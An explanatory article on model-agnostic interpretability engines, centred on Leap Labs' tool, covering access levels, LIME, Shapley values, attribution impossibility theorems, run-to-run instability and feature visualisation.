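# Model-agnostic interpretability engines: aims, reproducibility and the limits of architecture-independent explanation

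## What is a model-agnostic interpretability engine?

An interpretability engine is software that takes a trained machine-learning model and returns a human-readable account of what the model has learned. A model-agnostic engine would do so for any model, whatever its internal design. The start-up Leap Labs set itself this goal in 2023, in *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*. The announcement also said that such a tool's output should not depend on random starting points, and that the tool should assume as little as possible about the models it examines. Even if a tool can meet these conditions, its explanations may not be true.

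### What training leaves behind

A trained model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. For example, a network that sorts photographs of biopsy slides into benign and malignant takes a grid of pixel values as input and outputs a score for each class. It computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular slide are its activations. They change from slide to slide, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A model's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, how many there are and how they connect. A convolutional network sweeps small filters across the image, a recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and a transformer uses an operation called attention, in which the computation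 for each part of the input can use information from every other part.

Training begins with random weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled slides through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the amount by which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. (The same calculus can give the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels of the input, and many interpretability tools rely on that.)

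Training a network to detect malignancy produces a file of weights, not a written rule. The weights are enough to score a slide, but they don't include a reason for the score. Suppose that most of the malignant slides in the training set came from a laboratory that marks its slides in ink. The network can reach a low error by responding to the ink, and its accuracy on further slides from that laboratory will look excellent. The documentation of Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine* explains why someone would want the tool with nearly the same example, a cancer classifier that has learned to detect lab markings instead of the shape of cells.

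### The engine as announced and as shipped

According to Leap Labs, its co-founder Jessica Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what her models had learned from their data, and she found the existing interpretability methods disappointing. The engine that she and her colleagues announced in 2023 takes a model, ideally with all or a representative part of its training data, and returns "human-parseable explanations of what the model 'knows'".

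The announcement set out research principles as well as the product. It said that interpretability algorithms should give consistent outputs "regardless of any random initialisation". They should also make minimal assumptions about architectures and data types, because the company meant to build for next year's models. Hyperparameters, the settings fixed before a method runs, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of steps, should always have a theoretical motivation. The company did not count working well in practice as a reason for choosing a setting, and it thought it even worse to adjust a method until its results look sensible to people.

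The rule about hyperparameters requires a definition of the right answer, because a setting cannot be derived from theory without one, and the field has not agreed on one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, still list the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation among the key obstacles, and add that producing an interpretation is often ad hoc.

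Leap Labs ran into the problem in its own product. According to piwheels' *leap-ie*, a page on a package index, the first version came out on 7 September 2023 and the latest on 4 June 2024. Both the early releases and the latest accept only image classifiers written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. For each class the engine generates a prototype, a synthetic image that drives the score for that class as high as possible. One setting, already present in the September 2023 release, penalises fine-grained patterns in this image. Leap Labs told users to raise it if the prototypes came out noisy and lower it if they came out blurry, and admitted that the best value "depends on your model architecture and is hard for us to predict". The company compared the adjustment to focusing a microscope, but a microscope user knows roughly what a sharp image looks like, whereas nobody knows beforehand whether the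 pattern a network responds to is smooth or grainy. The setting therefore breaks two of the company's rules, because it varies with the architecture and the user tunes it by eye. The size of each step in the search was also set by a rule of thumb at first, at about one per cent of the input range, but by the latest version the software searched for it automatically. Users no longer have to judge that value by eye, though it still has no theoretical basis.

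### Aims and objections

The company had several uses in mind for the engine. It thought robust methods would make it easier to find failures in powerful, opaque systems, and hoped that demonstrating those failures publicly would encourage caution. It also expected regulators to require audits soon, and thought these should rest on good interpretability work. Finally, narrow scientific models might contain patterns that no human had noticed, which an engine could make legible. This last aim later became central to the company's work through the Discovery Engine, which *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes as an automated system for scientific discovery. Open Philanthropy, in *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*, recommended a grant of $230,000 to the company for its original work on model-agnostic interpretability.

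Commenters on the announcement worried mainly about incentives. One asked how a for-profit company would earn its money and whether it had considered a legal form that protects its mission as well as its shareholders. Rumbelow answered that the company would probably either sell access to the engine, with free or subsidised use for some researchers, or open the source code and charge for a hosted version. It was still considering its legal form. Another commenter objected that the research ethos could justify work that looks like safety research but makes AI systems more capable, and asked what processes would prevent this. Rumbelow replied that the benefit of understanding models outweighs the risk of small gains in capability, since those gains would mostly be limited to one model trained on one dataset (for instance, from correcting a bias with better data). This is a reasonable guess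 about where the gains would fall, but Rumbelow did not describe any process for preventing such work.

In the sharpest exchange, a commenter who liked the plans for regulation saw no motivation for speeding up scientific discovery, called it possible "safety washing", and knew of hardly any case where interpretability had produced useful knowledge of a domain. Rumbelow cited three published examples and stressed that the company meant only narrow systems. The commenter then granted that the work might well be useful, but said that methods developed on narrow systems might still carry their own risks. Nobody in the thread asked whether a tool can be independent of random initialisation at all.

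### What a tool may see

How much an engine can assume about a model depends on the access it needs. Each kind of access makes different techniques possible and rules out some models.

| Access | What a tool can do with it | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Choose inputs and record outputs | An input that one can vary in meaningful ways, and an output that one can compare |
| Gradients | Compute how a score responds to a tiny change in every input value at once | Smooth arithmetic from input to output, and software that can run it backwards |
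| Activations | Record the internal numbers for an input, or overwrite them | Internal layers whose numbers mean something from one input to the next |
| Named internal parts | Address one specific component, such as an attention operation in a given layer | A known family of architectures that has this component |
| Training data | Test the model on realistic inputs, and look for the origin of what it learned | Nothing about the model's design, but a data holder who is willing to share |

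Query access varies in how much of the model's output a tool receives. If the slide network returns a score, a tool can cover one patch of the slide after another and record how far the score drops each time. With only the label "malignant", the tool can detect an effect only when the label changes. The Leap engine requires raw scores and does not accept even probabilities.

Gradients are easy to use with a wide class of models. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) presents a method that uses only gradients, so it runs on a variety of architectures and layer types without extra programming. But gradients don't help with some models, such as random forests. A random forest passes each case down many branching yes-or-no questions, so its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes the gradient uninformative.

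A tool with access to a model's activations can look for features, which are properties of the input that researchers take the model to represent, often as directions in activation space. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that reconstructs activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. According to *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning*, the training objective combines a reconstruction loss, which penalizes inaccurate copies of the activations, with a sparsity loss, which penalizes using many features at once. Finding a feature does not by itself explain a decision. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it.

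To explain a network's computation, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of its parts and connections that reproduce a given behaviour. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI turned this idea into a research programme in 2020, and *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* treats their work as a foundation of the field. A tool for finding circuits usually needs names for the network's parts. The software interp-engine, which Lin announced in *Introducing* (2026), offers 34 standardised points at which a researcher can read or change the internals of language models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin also calls it an interpretability engine, but in the different sense that it gives fast, uniform access to the internals and leaves the explaining to the user.

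The literature on AI audits classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but papers define grey-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model, white-box access as access to everything inside it, and grey-box access as access to some of the inside, such as activations or sampling probabilities. It puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead defines grey-box access as access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool traces without the model's internals. Grey-box access may therefore include activations under the first definition but not under the second. It is safer to distinguish query access, which lets a tool only choose inputs and see outputs,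 from internal access, which also lets it read gradients, activations or weights.

This difference matters in practice for audits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only query access and little time to use it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with only query access could not use an engine that needs gradients. Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluators should get more access, rather than that tools should work with less.

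### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

In the older usage, a model-agnostic method has only query access to the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, recommended treating the model as a black box because its builders could then use any model, replace it without retraining the people who read the explanations, and compare two models in the same terms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the word in the same way when it lists independence from a system's inner workings among the merits of black-box audits.

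Rumbelow adopted this narrow sense in 2022, before the company existed. She wrote that a model-agnostic method needs neither gradients nor activations. It works by changing the input and watching the output, so it would work equally well on a system of water pipes or a person in a box with a list of instructions. She wanted such methods because tools built for current architectures might fail on future ones. One commenter objected to her use of the term. He argued that a method could read a model's internals and still work on new architectures, and he expected AI alignment to need methods of that kind. Another reader doubted this, arguing that anyone who examines a model's internals must expect to find something specific there, which is already an assumption about the model. A third noted that one can describe any model as a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, but that a description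 this general leaves almost nothing useful to prove about the model.

A method can be called model-agnostic even if it uses a model's internals. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output score backwards through its operations and divides it among the inputs. Programmers used to rewrite it for each architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee, Halverson and Millan Arias (2025) built a version that covered 99.99 per cent of 31,465 computation nodes in 15 architectures, without adjusting it for any of them. They call it model-agnostic, though it works entirely through the network's internals. Here "any model" means any neural network. In software the range can be narrower still. *TDHook* (2025), which presents an interpretability framework, includes a table comparing such frameworks. One column records whether each framework accepts arbitrary models, meaning arbitrary PyTorch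 models.

The term "model-agnostic" therefore needs a stated range. In the wide sense, a method is model-agnostic if it applies across architectures, whatever parts of the model it reads. The company's own tools fit the term only in this sense. AI Tinkerers' *Leap Labs*, a listing for a demonstration, advertises a model-agnostic method that infers a classifier's features from the model alone. But the shipped engine improves its prototypes step by step at a tunable learning rate, which strongly suggests that it uses gradients, and that would disqualify it under the 2022 definition. Rumbelow's more recent method goes further inside the model. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides language models' activations into regions, each anchored by an observed activation.

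### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single output. For example, a network might classify a slide as malignant because of a dark smear at the upper left. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour in general. The Leap engine provides global explanations through prototypes and local ones through feature isolation, which marks the parts of an image that support a given class.

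The announcement promised an account of what the model has learned, which is a global explanation and harder to give than a local one. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that one can easily explain why a model rates "This is not bad" as positive without being able to explain the whole sentiment model. In their experience, global explanations tend to be either unreadable or too simple to represent the original model. Local explanations can't simply be added together to make a global one, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on the other features present. The slide network might classify slides by ink when there is ink and by cell nuclei when there is none. The explanations of a marked slide and a clean slide would then contradict each other, though both would be correct. The correct global explanation is the conditional rule that combines them, which a user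 will find only if the sample includes both kinds of slide.

### Two seeds and three properties

A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers. The training seed determines the model's random initial weights, while the tool seed determines the random numbers used by the interpretability method. In the Leap engine, the search for a prototype can start from random noise, an option that Leap Labs recommended "for more varied results with different random seeds". By default, the search starts from a uniform image, so the output does not depend on a random starting point, although someone still had to choose that image.

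Suppose a user runs an engine of this kind to explain the slide network. With the tool seed set to 0, it produces a picture of an ink mark, and it produces the same picture when run again with that seed. This is repeatability, which any program can have if it handles its random numbers properly. When the user changes the tool seed to 1, the engine produces a picture of swollen nuclei, so it lacks seed independence. It would have both properties if it produced the ink mark from every seed.

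Neither repeatability nor independence from the seed shows whether the network uses the ink. To find out, the user can erase the marks from malignant slides and see whether the scores fall, or add marks to benign ones and see whether the scores rise. This tests faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of how the model works or behaves. A tool that returned the same grey square for every model would be perfectly repeatable and independent of its seed, but worthless. Conversely, the tool that drew ink from one seed and nuclei from another may have been faithful both times, if the network responds to both and each search happened to end at a different one.

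Changing the training seed can also change what a network learns. Suppose the hospital retrains its network on the same slides from new random weights, and the second network relies on nuclei where the first relied on ink. A faithful engine must explain the two networks differently. If the announcement's "any random initialisation" included the model's own, the demand would require a false explanation whenever two training runs learned different things. The sentence is about interpretability algorithms, so it more naturally refers to the tool's seed. Determining whether two networks have learned the same thing is a separate problem. Sun and Toneva call it interpretive equivalence and try to decide it without first spelling out either interpretation.

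Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check because, outside toy cases, nobody knows the right answer. Rumbelow has made this point about her own recent work. A network might represent a single human concept in several scattered places, so an accurate result would look like a failure of the method. It is also easy to develop methods whose results look sensible but miss what the model is doing. She therefore prefers causal tests, in which the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect on the output.

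An explanation can pass such tests and still provide no information about cancer. A reader of Rumbelow's *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observed that learning about the world from an explained model requires assuming both that the explanation fits the model and that the model fits the process behind the data. For example, it might be true that a network relies on the ink on slides, but a pathologist would learn from this only how one laboratory labels them.

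## What can a tool learn from inputs and outputs alone?

A tool with query access can learn about a model only through the inputs it chooses and the way it summarises the outputs. The best-known methods of this kind return an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. For the slide network, this means covering one patch at a time with a grey square and recording how far the score falls. A slide with 400 patches takes 401 queries, and the recorded drops form a map of the slide. A researcher commenting on Rumbelow's 2022 argument for query-only methods thought occlusion worked very well and had seen no good argument that more mathematical methods work better.

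However, occlusion can miss features that affect the score. Suppose a slide has two ink marks and either one is enough for the maximum score. Covering one mark doesn't change the score because the other is still visible, so the map shows no effect from ink. The tool would have to cover both at once, but it can't try every combination of patches, since 400 patches have 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. LIME and methods based on Shapley values remove several parts together, usually in a limited sample of combinations, and summarize the results as one score per part.

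### Fitting a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. O'Reilly's introductory article, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, works through a photograph of a tree frog. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and makes many variants in which a random selection of superpixels is grey. It queries the classifier for the probability of "tree frog" in each variant, then fits a linear model that predicts this probability by adding up one weight for every visible superpixel. Variants that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The explanation is the set of superpixels with the largest positive weights, mainly the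 frog's face.

In symbols, the explanation of the input x is the simple model

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to explain, G is a family of simple models and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ω usually just limits the number of non-zero weights. The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

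The sum is over the variants z. For each one, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts are still present. D is a distance, and the width σ determines how quickly a variant's influence falls with its distance from x.

LIME can expose real faults in a model. The O'Reilly article describes a random forest that classified newsgroup messages as Christianity or atheism, with 92.4 per cent accuracy on the test messages. LIME's explanation of one message pointed to the word "posting", which is part of the email header. The word appeared in 21.6 per cent of the training messages but in only two from the Christianity group, so the forest could score well without using anything about religion.

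The explanation can only use parts that someone has chosen beforehand. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no selection of visible superpixels can express why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because it responds to the colour of the whole picture. Someone must also choose the width σ, which is hard to set, particularly when inputs have many features, according to *Regional Explanations* (2026).

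### Sharing out the score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. When the team is a set of features, the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. With p features in a set N, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{j} of ( |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ) · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

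Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and all others take their baseline values. If the baseline is a collection of training examples, v(S) is the average output over them. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average change in the output when j is restored, if we start from the baseline and restore the features one at a time in every possible order.

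The function f = x₁x₂ + x₃ outputs 2 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at a baseline of zeros. Restoring x₃ always adds 1. Restoring x₁ adds 1 if x₂ has already been restored and nothing otherwise. Since x₂ comes first in half of the orders, x₁ scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does x₂. The three scores add up to 2, the difference in output. Occlusion would give every feature a score of 1, for a total of 3, because removing either x₁ or x₂ sets the whole product x₁x₂ to zero.

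Words can interact in this way too. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a recurrent network that rated "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave both "not" and "bad" positive weights, although only their combination made the sentence positive.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The usual software, SHAP, therefore estimates them. Its KernelSHAP method samples combinations, fills in the missing features from a set of background examples and fits a weighted linear model to get the scores. Even so, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit decisions with ten features each.

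### Different functions with the same scores

The function g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ has the same Shapley values as f. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers f by 1 and g by only 0.5. A third function, h = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + x₃, also has the same Shapley values. In h, either x₁ or x₂ is enough to give the same output, so setting only x₁ to 0 changes nothing.

| Function | Shapley values | Drop when x₁ becomes 0 | Drop when x₁ and x₂ become 0 | LIME weight of x₁ |
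|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: both x₁ and x₂ needed | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| g: each adds half | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h: either is enough | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The LIME weights come from a fit to all eight combinations of present and absent features, with a constant term, no limit on the number of weights, straight-line distance and σ = 1. They differ across the three functions, but they also depend on σ. As σ shrinks, the weight of x₁ in f approaches 1, its occlusion score. As σ grows, the weight approaches 0.5, its Shapley value. The user's choice of σ therefore determines whether LIME more closely resembles occlusion or Shapley values.

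All of these numbers are correct. A Shapley value of 0.5 is the right average over the orders, but it shouldn't be read as the effect of a particular change to the input. Users often want to know that effect, such as whether a higher income would get an applicant the loan or whether erasing the ink would change the diagnosis.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods, those that are complete and linear, can't avoid such coincidences. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values in their usual form satisfy both conditions,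 as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or that it falls, using only the attribution. The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary across the interval and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline must put some weight on the region just outside. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with standard ReLU units, which compute functions made of straight pieces, satisfy the second assumption.

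Under these assumptions, no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second hypothesis, that the user recognises that this hypothesis holds. Specificity is the same measure for the first hypothesis. By the theorem, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, which a user can achieve by ignoring the model and tossing a coin.

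A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a loan model uses only income, scaled so that the applicant is at 0 and the baseline is at 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0) − f(1). Let one model's output rise from 0 to 0.1 as income goes from 0 to 0.1, then fall back to 0 at income 1. Let a second model's output be the negative of the first's. Both attributions are zero, yet a small rise in income helps the applicant under the first model and hurts them under the second. The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour near the input and changes the function further away to give the attribution any desired value.

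Bilodeau and colleagues went further than the comparison of f with g. They showed that, for every difference in local behaviour that a user might want to detect, there are two models that differ in that respect and have the same score. It would not be alarming if only some different functions shared a score, because that is true of any short summary of a complicated function.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it leaves open whether the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks from different seeds on each. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. They also proved that, for one very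 simple class of polynomials, the sign of any complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly, and a gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. The theorem also doesn't cover the conditional form of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that fit the remaining ones, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results to hold there and to require a different proof technique. LIME and occlusion fall outside the theorem because their scores need not add up to the required total. But a method the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. In the same experiments, LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data but was about as good as guessing on images.

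More theorems of this type have followed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently.

### How far the scores change between runs

LIME and sampled Shapley values also depend on the tool seed. Each LIME run draws new variants of the input and therefore fits the linear model to different data. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable, but only by reusing one random sample and ignoring the others. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples have little weight, but later work disagrees. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users should not overlook, and *Green LIME*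 (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, adds that a user who sees the explanation change can't tell whether the tool or the model caused the change.

How serious this instability is depends on the data and the number of queries. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, LIME averaged 0.889, and two variants scored 0.852 and 0.723. All ten runs divided each image into the same superpixels, so the test didn't measure instability from that step.

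Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared LIME with KernelSHAP on one random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Over repeated explanations of the same 120 people, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent, though the comparison isn't quite fair because KernelSHAP made 60,000 model evaluations for each explanation and LIME made 5,000. Patel also rounded people's ages into a few bins before passing them to the forest, in six different ways. In four of the six, LIME's score for age moved no more than it does between two runs on unrounded data, so a user could not have distinguished the effect of the rounding from chance. The rounding barely changed the order of the features, and rerunning LIME changed it more.

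Shapley estimates can also vary a great deal between runs. Hwang and colleagues show two runs explaining the same network's confident prediction of bad credit for the same applicant. One ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the top three features change completely. But they found changes in the top features across four datasets and several kinds of model, even for confident predictions. Measuring only the overall change in scores could miss these changes, because a small change in scores is enough to reorder features with similar scores.

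The common remedy is to replace the random background examples with a few cluster averages. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, this made the runs more alike by changing the quantity the tool estimated, and the scores could then differ sharply from those computed with the full training data.

### Why the methods disagree with one another

Before most of this work, Krishna, Han and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on the same models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They either ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

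On a network that predicts defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95 per cent of their top superpixels, but the rankings of individual pixels by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient-based method, had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement seems to depend heavily on the unit of explanation, since there are far fewer superpixels than pixels to rank.

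Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often met such disagreements in their work. In a separate study they showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values give x₁ three different scores in f for this reason, even though the whole function is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same way of perturbing inputs and the same definition of a feature's absence. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and how they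 count interactions such as x₁x₂. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out, in a study of flood detection from radar images, that even a single method can give conflicting explanations when these settings change.

Explanation methods can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate. This weakens the proposal in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) to train models so that these methods agree about them. A user of such a model would have fewer conflicting explanations to resolve, but no better evidence that the shared explanation is correct.

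### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods query the model on artificial inputs. If a tool covers part of a pathology slide with a grey square, the network may respond to the square itself as well as to the loss of the cells beneath it. The network's scores were fitted to real slides, so good accuracy on real test slides is no evidence that its scores on altered ones are reliable.

Tabular data has the same problem. KernelSHAP combines values from the person whose prediction it is explaining with values from other people, which can produce a 19-year-old with a doctorate and thirty years of marriage. LIME usually varies features independently. Patel notes that if a table stores occupation as a separate yes-or-no column for each job, LIME can create people with two occupations or none. A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic inputs. Patel cites earlier work in which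 an adversary made the LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless. The model only has to discriminate on realistic inputs and give unbiased predictions on the unrealistic ones that the tool sends.

One repair, used by the conditional form of SHAP, is to fill in missing values so that they fit the rest of the input, but the scores then reflect patterns in the data as well as the model. *GRANITE* gives an example in which a feature x₄ enters the model only as 2x₄ but is correlated with another feature, x₃. The effect of x₄ is a straight line with ordinary filling, but conditional filling adds a curved part that comes entirely from the correlation. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that conditional scores can give a large score to a feature the model ignores. This is a serious problem for an engine that is supposed to explain the model, and more sampling can't fix it.

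### The dolphin on the sand

Another commenter on Rumbelow's post objected that local scores miss general rules. For example, a dolphin classifier might rely on the background colour when the animal is in water and on the animal's shape when the background isn't blue. Someone who tested it only on dolphins in water would never learn about the second rule.

In the simplest case, the classifier answers "dolphin" if the background is blue or the shape is right, which is the function h without x₃. For a dolphin in water, occlusion gives both the background and the shape a score of zero, because hiding one leaves the other, which is enough for the same answer. Shapley values give each of them 0.5, the same as for a classifier that requires both. So the objection is correct about single attributions, and the problem is worse than the commenter suggested, because these scores don't properly describe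 even the rule for water.

Query access is still enough to find the rule, using four pictures: a dolphin in water, water alone, a dolphin on sand, and sand alone. The classifier would label the first three "dolphin" but not the last. But somebody has to think of testing sand. The commenter suggested finding the circuit that responds to dolphins in water and working out every condition that activates it, which requires internal access and a method for doing so. As a partial remedy for text models, Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed explaining a small set of predictions chosen to differ from one another, but they didn't know how to extend this to images or tables.

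### Asking one question directly

The strongest argument for query-only methods is that they run on any model, including random forests, whose gradients carry no information, and commercial systems whose owners reveal only the output. Rumbelow also defended them against the poor reputation of saliency maps, the heat maps that mark important pixels, by pointing out that the best-known failures involved gradient-based maps. Those failures appeared in tests that replace a network's weights with random ones.

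A user with a specific question can also skip the attribution and test the model directly, which avoids the theorem. To find out whether the slide network uses ink, erase the ink and compare the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many queries a test of this kind needs. They assume that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. The user wants to know whether the output stays at zero while a feature moves by up to δ, or reaches at least ε somewhere. The test tries n random values and reports an effect if any output is above zero. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

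1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40 per cent chance of finding the effect, and ten queries find it more than 99 per cent of the time.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when the effect depends on several features together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per query is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a reliable test needs roughly 20,000 queries. For twenty pixels, the same formula gives about 200 million. They also proved that no method of choosing queries avoids this exponential growth, even if each query also returns the gradient. The proof starts with a model whose output is zero everywhere and divides the input space into small cubes. At least one cube must be very unlikely to receive a query. A second model with a small bump inside that cube returns the same outputs as the first unless a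 query lands there.

Even these numbers depend on the limit L, which a finite set of queries can't confirm, because a narrow spike between two tested inputs would leave every recorded output unchanged. For example, a slide network might work perfectly except when a certain pattern of a dozen pixels appears. A tool that never tries that pattern will get the same outputs from this network as from a sound one.

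## Can a tool show what a model has learned without any data?

A tool that can compute gradients can search more effectively than one that tries inputs at random. It can follow the gradient of the malignancy score step by step until it has built a high-scoring image, without using any real slides. If the network responds to ink, the image might contain ink even when no slide in the test set does. The search can still miss a narrow spike in the score, because the gradient elsewhere may not point towards it.

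### Feature visualisation

Researchers call this technique feature visualisation and have applied it to image networks since 2009. The program starts with random noise, runs it through the network and computes the gradient of a chosen output or internal unit. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this number, then repeats the cycle several hundred times. For a class c, the aim is to find

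x̂ = argmax over x of h_c(x)

where h_c(x) is the class's logit, the raw score for input x before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

Without further constraints, the search usually ends at an image that has a very high score but in which people can't recognise anything. Practical versions therefore restrict the search. The best-known one, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image at each step, so a pattern has to raise the score despite these changes. It also builds the image from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels. People chose these restrictions partly because they make the images easier to read, so Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* whether the attractive results accurately show what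 a network responds to.

### Synthetic images and photographs inside the network

One way to check is to compare the network's activations for synthetic images and photographs. If a synthetic image of a cat contains the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this idea into a measure called path similarity. They recorded a layer's activations for two inputs, ranked each set by size, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They then rescaled the results for each layer so that two photographs typically score 1 if they are from the same class and 0 if they are from different classes.

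They applied the measure to InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, with ten visualisations for each of ten classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain this, because in most layers, photographs from a collection that shares no classes with ImageNet still had much more in common with others of their own class.

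### How Prototype Generation works

Leap Labs' *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) defined a prototype as an input that maximises a class's logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for natural inputs. Specifically, the prototype's activations at every layer should be closer to the class average than those of any photograph from that class.

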